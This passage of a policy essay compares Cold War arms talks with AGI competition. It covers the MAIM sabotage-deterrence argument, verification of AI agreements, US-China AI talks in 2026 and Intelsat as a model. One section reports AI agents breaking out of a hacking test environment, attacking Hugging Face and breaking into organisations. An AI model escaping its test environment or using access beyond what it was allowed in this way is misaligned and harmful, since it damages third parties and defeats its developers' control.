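| ABM Treaty | Neither side may withdraw for ten years | The same |
| Testing of defences | No tests of space components outside laboratories | Whatever research, development and testing the ABM Treaty permits |
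| By the end of 1991 | Strategic offensive arms cut by half | The same |
| By the end of 1996 | All strategic arms gone, including bombers | All offensive ballistic missiles gone |
| After ten years | The two sides negotiate what comes next | Either side may deploy defences, unless both agree otherwise |

The two sides almost settled their difference over bombers in conversation. Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, Gorbachev agreed that they could, and George Shultz, the American Secretary of State, said, "Let's do it."

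Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on whether to confine SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan acknowledged that the ABM Treaty could be read strictly or liberally, and his text did not specify which reading applied. Under the liberal reading, the United States could have tested weapons in space for ten years while the Soviet Union dismantled its missiles, and then deployed a tested system. Gorbachev said he was not trying to bury SDI, since laboratory research could continue, but he would not sign without the restriction. Reagan answered that research eventually has to go outdoors. He saw the shield as insurance in case some future madman built missiles again, like keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons.

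Both men also talked about their critics at home. Reagan had promised the American public that he would not give up SDI. Gorbachev said that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he cut Soviet missiles while the United States prepared a space defence. Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favour and complained that the talks were failing over one word. Gorbachev considered it a matter of principle, and the meeting ended without a deal.

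### Why nobody believed the offer to share

If both countries had the shield, neither could use it to cover a first strike, so a reliable promise to share it would have removed much of the Soviet objection. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share milking machines. His adviser Georgy Arbatov told the American negotiators that their proposals required "an exceptional level of trust".

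The promise was weak even if Reagan was sincere. The technology did not exist, and the United States would probably have had to hand it over in the late 1990s, years after Reagan had left office. The commitment problem arises again here, because by then the Soviet Union would have given up its missiles and would have had little left to bargain with.

Savranskaya and Blanton wonder what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted the offer. The United States would have been under pressure to deliver, probably against fierce opposition from its military. Gorbachev could have asked for joint research from the start, which would have tested the offer while he still had missiles he could refuse to give up.

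### How Moscow dropped its demand

Gorbachev said as he left that his concessions would remain on offer (*Concessions to Stay on Table, Gorbachev Says*, Los Angeles Times, 1986). On 30 October the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner council, discussed a softer position that would allow tests in the air and at sites on the ground, but not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton say that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula. That seems overstated, because the two sides' dispute had been about testing in space. In any case, the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, soon weakened Reagan and removed some of his closest aides.

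Meanwhile the Soviet Union looked for ways to defeat a shield. Two days after the summit, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry for proposals, and by July 1987 it had two detailed programmes. One would make missiles harder to stop, for example by shortening the time their engines burned, adding decoys, and splitting each missile into several targets soon after launch. The other would attack the shield's satellites. Most of the measures used proven technology and were fairly cheap. The Soviet Union never deployed the missile countermeasures, but Podvig argues that having the plans gave its leaders the confidence to cut their offensive weapons without any limit on SDI.

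On 8 December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington. It eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and allowed on-site inspections, but it did not restrict SDI.

The talks also held back the Soviet Union's own space weapons. In 1985 it had accelerated Skif, a project to put an anti-satellite laser in orbit. Early in 1987, with the negotiations in mind, officials cancelled the first test craft's experiments that looked most like weapons tests. The craft flew that May, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit, and all work on its successor had stopped by September.

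### Did SDI force the Soviet Union to negotiate?

Supporters of SDI argue that it confronted the Soviet Union with a technological contest it could not afford, forcing it to make concessions and finally accept defeat. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, has always taken the milder view that SDI played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

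Podvig disagrees, and he has better documents. The papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, show that Soviet military planners did not specifically take SDI into account until about 1985. By then Moscow had already agreed to return to the arms talks it had left in 1983, and its main positions had hardly changed. Podvig found no sign that Moscow ever considered trading strategic missiles for limits on SDI, and it was prepared to wait. SDI also put little extra strain on the Soviet economy, since most of the Soviet projects were older than SDI and many never got beyond plans on paper.

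He also thinks the programme did harm by strengthening the officials who wanted an arms race and encouraging work on better missiles. One design from that period entered service in 1997 as the Topol-M. Podvig (2013) had already called SDI "counterproductive as a bargaining chip".

Kataev's papers are a better guide to weapons programmes than to Gorbachev's private fears, and the urgent order for countermeasures after Reykjavik suggests that SDI did worry him. Both sides of the dispute can also explain why Moscow dropped its demand, either because it gave in or because it found a cheaper answer to SDI. The timing favours Podvig, because the demand lapsed soon after the countermeasure plans were ready, and the Soviet leadership did not seriously debate moving military resources to the civilian economy until about 1988.

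Fear of SDI led the Soviet Union to demand limits that the United States never accepted, and the two countries reached their first big agreement after the fear had eased. If that is typical, the second route depends on what a rival can do about the programme it fears. The Soviet Union could build decoys to counter SDI, and an AGI programme's rivals would need some equivalent.

### The argument for mutual sabotage

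*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI has an equivalent of nuclear mutual assured destruction, because rivals can disable an AI project before it succeeds. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They argue mainly against a Manhattan Project to build AGI, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, proposed in November 2024.

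Like Katzke and Futerman, they start from a rival's fear of losing its power to retaliate. A superintelligence might find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that now survive by hiding, or finally make missile defence work. They call the result a strategic monopoly. The rival must also fear that the project will escape control, which they consider likely if AI systems take over AI research at full speed.

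The rival's fear is the most important premise. In the earlier numerical example, the chances were 0.6 for the leader, 0.2 for the rival and 0.2 for a disaster worth −100 to each. The leader's victory was worth 0 to the rival, the same as a race that nobody wins, so the rival would gain nothing by sabotaging the leader's project and its threat would be a bluff. If the rival instead considers the leader's victory as bad as disaster, racing is worth 20 − 60 − 20 = −60 to it. Sabotage that turns half of the leader's victories into a race that nobody wins raises this to 20 − 30 − 20 = −30, so the threat is real because the rival gains by carrying it out.

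The leader's value of racing also falls, from 40 to 30 − 20 = 10, so it will accept much less in a deal and tolerate a much higher risk of cheating. It would sign a 60 to 40 split even if secret cheating had a five in six chance of success; the previous limit was one in three. On these numbers, a credible threat of sabotage partly substitutes for verification.

Rivals also have to know about the project. Large data centres are visible, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that most AI companies are easy to spy on. They add that a large share of the top researchers at American companies are Chinese nationals. Their presence makes secrecy difficult, but expelling them would send talent abroad.

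Sabotage also has to be easier than protection. The paper describes responses that escalate from spying to covert interference, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. A state could bury its data centre to protect it, but this could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Burying it would not stop hackers or disloyal staff, and rivals could interfere during construction.

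If all this is right, a government that tries to monopolise AGI should expect to lose its investment, and a Manhattan Project would be self-defeating. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this situation already exists and needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, only a shared recognition of the facts. But they recommend measures to keep it stable that would take a good deal of negotiation. They want formal understandings, modelled on the ABM Treaty, that nobody will fortify data centres. A fortified data centre would free one side from the other's threat of sabotage, as SDI was meant to free the United States from the threat of Soviet missiles.

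The threat of sabotage would also give each state leverage to demand inspections of the other's projects, so that neither destroys a data centre that only serves ordinary customers. The paper even mentions joint off-switches. In its hopeful ending, fear of one another leads several countries to supervise a slow, cautious development of superintelligence and share the benefits, while economic growth improves their relations.

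### Would the threat work?

A rival may not detect a dangerous AGI project in time to stop it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a state that spreads a training run over 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, instead of putting all 100,000 in one place. Each site would draw about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. According to the paper, it is uncertain how well such training will work, but a state could easily bear a 30 per cent increase in cost. Faster AI progress would make the problem worse. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that automated research could fit a decade of progress into a year, in which case three-month-old intelligence would miss two and a half years' worth of progress.

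They answer that spies can watch people as well as buildings, and that a rival with doubts can demand inspections. This is convincing for today's companies. A secret national programme would be better guarded, although they think security good enough to stop a superpower would take years to build.

Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. Developers save copies of partly trained models, a rich state can replace damaged chips, and staff keep the knowledge they have gained. The paper's example of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Iran replaced the damaged machines and continued enriching.

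However, a rival could attack repeatedly, and a leader who expected that would have less reason to begin. But the paper does not resolve a tension between secrecy and deterrence. It recommends covert attacks partly because training runs often fail on their own, so sabotage is hard to recognise. A government that blames bad luck will try again. To be deterred, it has to know that someone attacked it and will do so again, but that knowledge brings back the diplomatic damage that secrecy was supposed to avoid.

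The attacks that would cause long delays are also the most likely to start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to reduce this danger by improving cyberattacks so that physical ones are unnecessary, building data centres far from cities, and making sure that each side understands how the other would escalate. These are sensible precautions, but they all assume that the victim will accept its loss, which a government that thinks it is months from superintelligence may not do.

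There is also some historical evidence that states hold back from sabotage. The paper mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States was then militarily far superior to China, an advantage China does not have over the United States today. The leading state knows that it is easier to threaten a nuclear power with sabotage than to carry it out.

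In the numerical example, if half of the successful attacks led to a war as bad as the disaster, racing would be worth −5 to the leader and −45 to the rival. The rival would still prefer this to being dominated, and both sides would have a stronger reason to settle first. But these values assume that the rival is certain that the leader's victory would mean domination. A rival that thought domination only 50% likely might find the risk of war too high.

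### Announcing the line in advance

Deterrence also requires the leader to know what will provoke an attack. Under MAIM, a state should expect sabotage if any rival believes the state's project poses an unacceptable risk, but the leader can't observe what its rivals believe. Hendrycks and colleagues include how to define thresholds among the "wicked" problems of AI strategy, which have no clean or final solution.

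One remedy is for governments to announce their thresholds before a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's ladder of responses, and its readiness to use it, to be common knowledge, as nuclear powers once mapped the steps towards a launch. A government could go further and say how it would respond to specific activities, such as training runs of a given size, the use of AI systems to do AI research without people, or the fortification of a data centre.

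Each of these lines has a weakness. A limit on the size of training runs is easy to state, but better algorithms will make smaller runs just as dangerous. Fully automated research is closer to the danger the paper describes, but AI systems take over research gradually, and two governments could honestly disagree about when people have stopped contributing. Fortification is the easiest to see, but it is only a sign of a dangerous project, and some dangerous projects would not be fortified. Any precise line also gives the leading country a reason to work just below it.

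At Reykjavik, the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on whether the ABM Treaty allowed tests in space, even though they had signed it fourteen years earlier with lawyers involved and a shared interest in clarity. A threshold for attacking a rival's AGI project would leave even more room for argument if one side announced it alone. Public promises are also hard to take back, as Reagan found with SDI, so a government that announces a threshold may feel obliged to attack when it would rather talk.

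Announcing a line still seems better than staying silent, as long as the government promises to demand an explanation before it does anything else. That would give the leader a chance to stop or to show that the suspicion is wrong. A government that announced a line would also find it hard to let its own laboratories cross it, so separate warnings from two governments could work almost like an agreement.

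### A threat that ends in inspections

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a short scenario, "Story 2", in which a threat does produce an agreement. The scenario was written in 2024 and set in early 2026, but the events it describes did not happen then. The paper presents it as a plausible future, not its main prediction.

In one scenario, an American company working with the government develops an AI system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, and no other state steals the system. China fears that the Americans will use the system to start an intelligence explosion, so it threatens war if development continues. To avoid a conflict that could become nuclear, the two governments agree that the United States will develop AI slowly and let China verify this. Most of the monitoring applies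 to the United States because China has few chips. China might also receive the previous generation of AI models, or a share of the economic gains.

The agreement's logic is sound, even though it looks humiliating for the United States. More inspectors go to the United States because it has at least four times as many chips as China. The Americans give up speed but keep the most capable system in the world. China gets protection from a sudden American breakthrough and gives up very little, since it was losing the race. The leader gives up less by sharing older models than by sharing new ones, and China benefits at once instead of waiting for a promise to be kept.

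The United States would still need to monitor China's smaller stock of chips, or it would gradually lose its lead by slowing down. Inspections would also carry a military risk. Stalin refused inspectors in 1946 partly because they could have identified targets for an attack. The United States would be showing its most dangerous rival where its data centres were, after that rival had threatened war. China could then make larger demands, knowing better what to attack if they were refused.

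The scenario doesn't explain how China convinces the Americans that its threat is real, which is the hardest step. Gorbachev offered deep cuts in Soviet weapons in exchange for a limit that would have fallen mainly on an American programme, and Reagan refused. In this scenario, China offers less than Gorbachev did and relies more on threats. An American president might decide that China was bluffing and refuse its demand, particularly after promising the public that the country would win.

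The argument also depends on nobody stealing the system. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that companies could stop a determined superpower from stealing their models. If they are right, China could copy the system and would not need to threaten war over it.

### Talks, war, theft or a faster race

A frightened rival will usually try the easiest response first. If the leader guards its model weights badly, the rival can steal them, which closes the gap between the two programmes and leaves both running. Better security prevents this and so makes threats and negotiations more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues expect extreme security measures to raise tension for much the same reason. A leader that secures its models this tightly should therefore offer its rivals some other way to learn what it is doing.

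A rival that thinks it can catch up will race. The Soviet decisions of July 1985 show how easily this happens even when experts doubt the technology, because a defence industry always has a project ready and diplomats may have no alternative to offer. By 1987 the talks with the United States had become an alternative, and the Soviet leadership let the Skif project end to protect them. This is an argument for starting talks about AI before any government comes to fear a rival's programme.

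War becomes more likely if the rival understands the danger late, or if it thinks a single attack would solve the problem. Doubts about how long sabotage would delay a programme are somewhat reassuring, because a rival that can hurt a programme but can't be sure of stopping it has a reason to bargain.

Fear therefore leads to talks only if the rival recognises the programme early and can seriously damage it, but cannot copy or overtake it. The leading country must believe the threat. It must also be able to offer a concession that its own public will tolerate and the rival can check. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev needed a limit on the Strategic Defense Initiative that Reagan had promised never to accept.

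## American and Chinese state AI programmes and their talks, 2024–2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue about AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Neither country had a publicly known national AGI programme at the time. Both governments put money into AI, favour their own companies and treat advanced chips as a strategic resource. But private companies still decide what the most capable models are for and pay for most of the work. Fear of a rival's state programme, which the Soviet Union felt in the 1980s, is therefore a poor explanation for these talks.

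### The call for an American Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems that equal or exceed people in every cognitive field and would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. Under the proposal, the executive branch could sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give the project's supplies a "DX rating", which obliges manufacturers to fill an order before any with a lower priority.

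With these powers the state would have set the goal, paid for much of the work and had first claim on the chips, while the companies remained privately owned. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected soon afterwards that the commission had given little evidence that China was racing to AGI. This was a serious gap, because a crash programme makes sense mainly as a response to a rival's programme. Congress has not created the programme.

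### The Genesis Mission

President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, also compares its effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose is narrower. It directs the Department of Energy to join the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories, some of which grew out of that project, into a single platform. Researchers will use the platform to train AI models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems to tackle, in fields such as fusion and critical materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them.

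The order provided no new money and depends on what Congress appropriates. The department announced about $320 million for the mission in December 2025, signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and made further awards in July 2026. Private spending is far larger. At the White House in January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years, more than a thousand times the department's $320 million.

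Genesis gives the government a secure computing platform and working relations with every leading American laboratory. It does not aim at AGI, take over any company or limit what companies may train. But the platform and the relations would be useful if a later president wanted a national programme. A suspicious foreign government might plan for that possibility, particularly since the order invites comparison with the atomic bomb.

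### "Super Intelligence" as government policy

In September 2026 Trump told the executive branch to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. American documents now use the new name for any AI, including ordinary chatbots, so a policy on Super Intelligence may have nothing to do with superintelligence in the older sense.

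On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that month that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The government's choice to begin with self-regulation suggests that it was not about to take control of these companies.

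Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, his Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The force has 120 days to report, so its conclusions are due in early 2027. The administration has not stated a budget for it, so it can coordinate and recommend, but nothing suggests that it will build anything. It could still propose a larger role for the state, and the choice of an intelligence chief to lead it suggests that the White House sees AI partly as a security matter.

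### China's plans and money

China has published more plans than the United States, and they are mostly about using AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets that can be met without building AGI. It calls for take-up of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The intended users include factories, hospitals and public services.

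China's state investment follows the same priorities. A state semiconductor fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024, and a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. Both buy stakes in companies and do not run laboratories. The chip fund is almost six times the size of the AI fund, which shows that the government thinks it is weakest in chips.

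The clearest signs of official Chinese interest in AGI are local. The city of Beijing issued measures to promote "general artificial intelligence" in 2023, and it supports a research institute named for that goal. DeepSeek, China's best-known AGI developer, is a private company that grew out of a hedge fund, but the state has tightened its control over the industry. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and regulators have pressed companies to buy Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's. These steps look like supervision of a strategic industry, and they would make a national programme easier to assemble.

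Either government could be hiding an AI programme. A secret Chinese project would have to take chips from companies that are already short of them, and a secret American one would need researchers whose colleagues would notice they were gone. These constraints make a very large hidden programme unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one doing preparatory work.

China presents itself abroad as the country that wants common rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai, and the government published an action plan that stressed development and help for poorer countries. Such a body could coordinate standards and share technology, but the proposal included no limit on frontier training runs and no inspectors. The proposal has little appeal in Washington. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said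 the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the American state broadcaster VOA.

### The argument for building first

The best-known case for an American national programme is "The Project", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, even if no one is planning one now, because once officials understand that the technology is militarily decisive, they will not leave it to start-ups. The leading laboratories would work for the state much as aircraft makers do, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

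Aschenbrenner gives practical reasons for a single government AGI project. Without state protection, he argues, Chinese intelligence would steal any American lead. He thinks a government should command a superintelligence, rather than a private chief executive, because a government has courts, elections and a chain of command. A single project could also pause to solve a safety problem without losing to a competing American laboratory. He expects close allies to join on the model of the Quebec Agreement and a wider group to receive the peaceful benefits. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal, and China would have no better choice than to accept.

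Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for a similar order of events in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), though he did not call for a single state project. He defined "powerful AI" as systems smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and slow its adversaries by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of the benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would find it better to stop competing than to fight a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democracies' victory in the Cold War.

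The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, replied within days in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He thinks researchers are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If so, whoever builds it first would lose control of it, and no one would win the race. He proposes that each country set binding safety standards for its own companies, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and forbid AGI until its developers can show that they can control it. Tegmark expects both governments to do this out of self-interest; the Chinese Communist Party, for example, does not want to hand power to a machine.

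A good deal of this dispute is about one number. In the earlier example the leader was three times as likely to win the race as its rival, and the chance of disaster was 0.2. Call that chance *d*, and let the two sides divide the remaining probability in the same proportion. Racing is then worth

75(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 75 − 175*d*

to the leader, and 25 − 125*d* to the rival. At *d* = 0.05 the leader can expect about 66 out of 100 by racing and the rival about 19, so a deal has only 15 to add. At *d* = 0.2 it has 60 to add. Above about 0.43, racing is worth less than nothing even to the leader, and both would be better off if AGI were never built. People who share the entente's optimism about control and people who share Tegmark's fears can reason equally well and recommend opposite policies.

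Amodei could fairly answer that the calculation compares racing with a deal, when a democracy's choice may be between racing and stopping alone. A country that stops alone lets its rival continue and does not escape the disaster. Tegmark's argument therefore works only if both governments believe him or an agreement stops them together. Drafts such as *AI 2040: Plan A* try to supply that agreement. The entente also has a weak point, which is its final bargain. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both promise China a share of the benefits once it can no longer insist on one, and Gorbachev had good reasons to reject a similar promise at Reykjavik. An offer to share now, including something China could keep if the deal broke down, would be worth more.

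### The laboratories raise the alarm

By the summer of 2026, the heads of the competing companies were among those asking for restraint. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environment during a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

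Employees in the industry signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI systems that improve their successors were starting to appear across the industry. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and cooperating globally. Anthropic immediately adopted the first proposal. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, posted that Amodei was right. Two years earlier, Amodei had wanted democracies to scale quickly and negotiate afterwards. His emphasis had changed considerably, although a coalition of democracies could slow down and still try to keep its lead.

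### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

American and Chinese officials held one meeting on the risks of AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the talks then lapsed.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, during the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) first describes a relationship of "strategic stability" and plans for further summits. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the two leaders touched only lightly on AI and cyber issues, and that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned the contest over technology.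 A commentary from Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, crediting the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue.

Four months later AI was a separate item on the agenda. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, spent part of the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington working on a channel for AI incidents. China's Commerce Ministry counted that weekend's discussion as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Bessent's counterpart was He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade, and neither man is responsible for AI laboratories or weapons.

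Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The Korea Times quotes the American fact sheet on the results, and *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the Chinese version.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
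| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Vocabulary | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" throughout |

The American and Chinese texts match in substance, unlike Reagan's and Gorbachev's accounts in 1986, but they contain very little. Neither commits anyone to limit a model, share a test result or admit an inspector. The White House announced a shared term that the Chinese news agency then did not use. This disagreement over the name matters only because it shows how little weight each side gave the other's wording.

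The two presidents also wanted different things from the talks. Trump wrote that he would "leave it exactly where it is" and rely on the Justice Department instead of new guardrails, and he claimed that China agreed. Xi said that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control. The Business Times' *‘Thucydides Trap’, Taiwan warning and AI divide* treats this difference as one of the main results of the summit. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A president with that priority values racing highly and will concede little in a bargain. Xi's statement also conceded little, since a general duty to manage AI would constrain the leading country at least as much as China.

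### What an incident channel can do

Berkowitz noted that some commentators compared the new channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but it was unclear which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to tell the other. Public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

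The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents is a more exact model for an AI agreement than a telephone line. It named the events each country had to report, such as an unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, or signs of interference with its warning systems. An AI version might list an agent that has escaped its developer's control, the theft of a frontier model's weights, or an attack on foreign computers that nobody ordered. Governments could agree on such a list even if they agreed on nothing else, because each would want to be warned.

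A hotline would still leave two difficulties. The other government may not answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. AI incidents also begin inside companies. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have spent that week assuming that the American state had attacked it, and Washington could not have corrected the mistake. The hotline therefore needs a domestic rule requiring laboratories to report incidents quickly to their own government, and a voluntary accord does not provide one.

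### November: Shenzhen and after

In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped to use the next round of talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. The exchange on testing would be the most useful part, because each side could learn how the other recognises a dangerous model, and any later agreement on thresholds would need that knowledge.

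Competition continued in the meantime. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, ending one way for Chinese companies to rent computing power in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi used the 19 November meeting in Shenzhen to ask for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and to repeat that AI must always remain under human control.

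Bessent went further in an interview with the television channel CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that people should be involved in any military decision SI makes, and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the interview.

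If both governments mean it, this agreement extends the nuclear promise of 2024 to conventional war. But VOA found no written statement from the talks that included it. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no military limits. It adds that human involvement could mean a commander approving a whole operation once or confirming every strike. The first reading would permit almost everything that armies are now building. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents, and that without defined limits, commanders under pressure may come to depend on the machine's advice. At the end of the month, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither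 government had yet explained how the understanding would work.

The separate AI dialogue was to follow on 27 November and was being prepared through the trade consultations, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue address what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have announced a result by the end of the month, or to have confirmed that the dialogue took place. The presidents were next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

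### What brought the two governments to talk

A state programme is the least likely cause of the talks. Genesis was six months old when the leaders met in Beijing, and it did not make AI a leading subject of that summit. China has publicly complained about chip controls, not about Genesis, and has made no demand on record like Gorbachev's that the Strategic Defense Initiative be confined to the laboratory. The US government worries about the use of Chinese models in cyberattacks and about losing its lead to Chinese companies.

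Progress in private laboratories explains more about why the talks happened. It put AI on the agenda in May, before the July attack, and by September both governments were treating the companies' heads as figures of state. Altman, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were all expected at Xi's state dinner. But progress alone could have led as easily to a dispute over chips as to a dialogue about risk.

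The incidents best explain the form of the agreement. The only practical measure the governments agreed on was a way to warn each other when a model does something serious that nobody intended, and they agreed on it two months after OpenAI's agents had done that. The timing is only circumstantial evidence, and neither government has published its reasons. A trade truce was also about to expire, and the two sides extended it by only two months, to January 2027. Officials who could not agree on tariffs had a reason to want something else to announce, and an AI dialogue required little of either side.

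If this is right, the talks began because both governments feared an accident in a company's data centre more than a secret project by the other. That fear gives them a shared interest in prompt warnings, and perhaps in better tests, but it gives neither a reason to accept limits on its own companies while Trump's priority is to preserve American leadership. An openly declared American AGI programme would change how the Chinese government weighs these concerns, and the Super Intelligence Force may be the first body with the standing to recommend one.

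## A US-led project shared with allies: Intelsat and the AGI proposal modelled on it

If the United States launched a national AGI programme, its allies would want a share in it. Britain won a share in the atomic bomb project in 1943 and lost most of it in 1946. A happier precedent is the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, through which the United States and its allies built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The philosopher William MacAskill has used Intelsat as the model for a draft treaty for an allied AGI project. His draft appears in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a paper from Forethought, the Oxford research nonprofit where he works.

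### Why the leader wanted partners

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but the United States was well ahead in communications satellites. It had the technology and the money to build a global system alone, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar.

AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, told regulators in 1960 that it planned its own satellite network. It was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky as seen from the ground, so it would have needed many of them and expensive ground stations. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries.

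The government had different aims. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the country could win the space race. He accepted two of their suggestions, a moon landing and a global satellite system, and announced both to Congress in May. Officials hoped that a network reaching developing countries would spread American culture and help keep those countries from turning communist. The armed forces preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and work with simple, portable ground stations.

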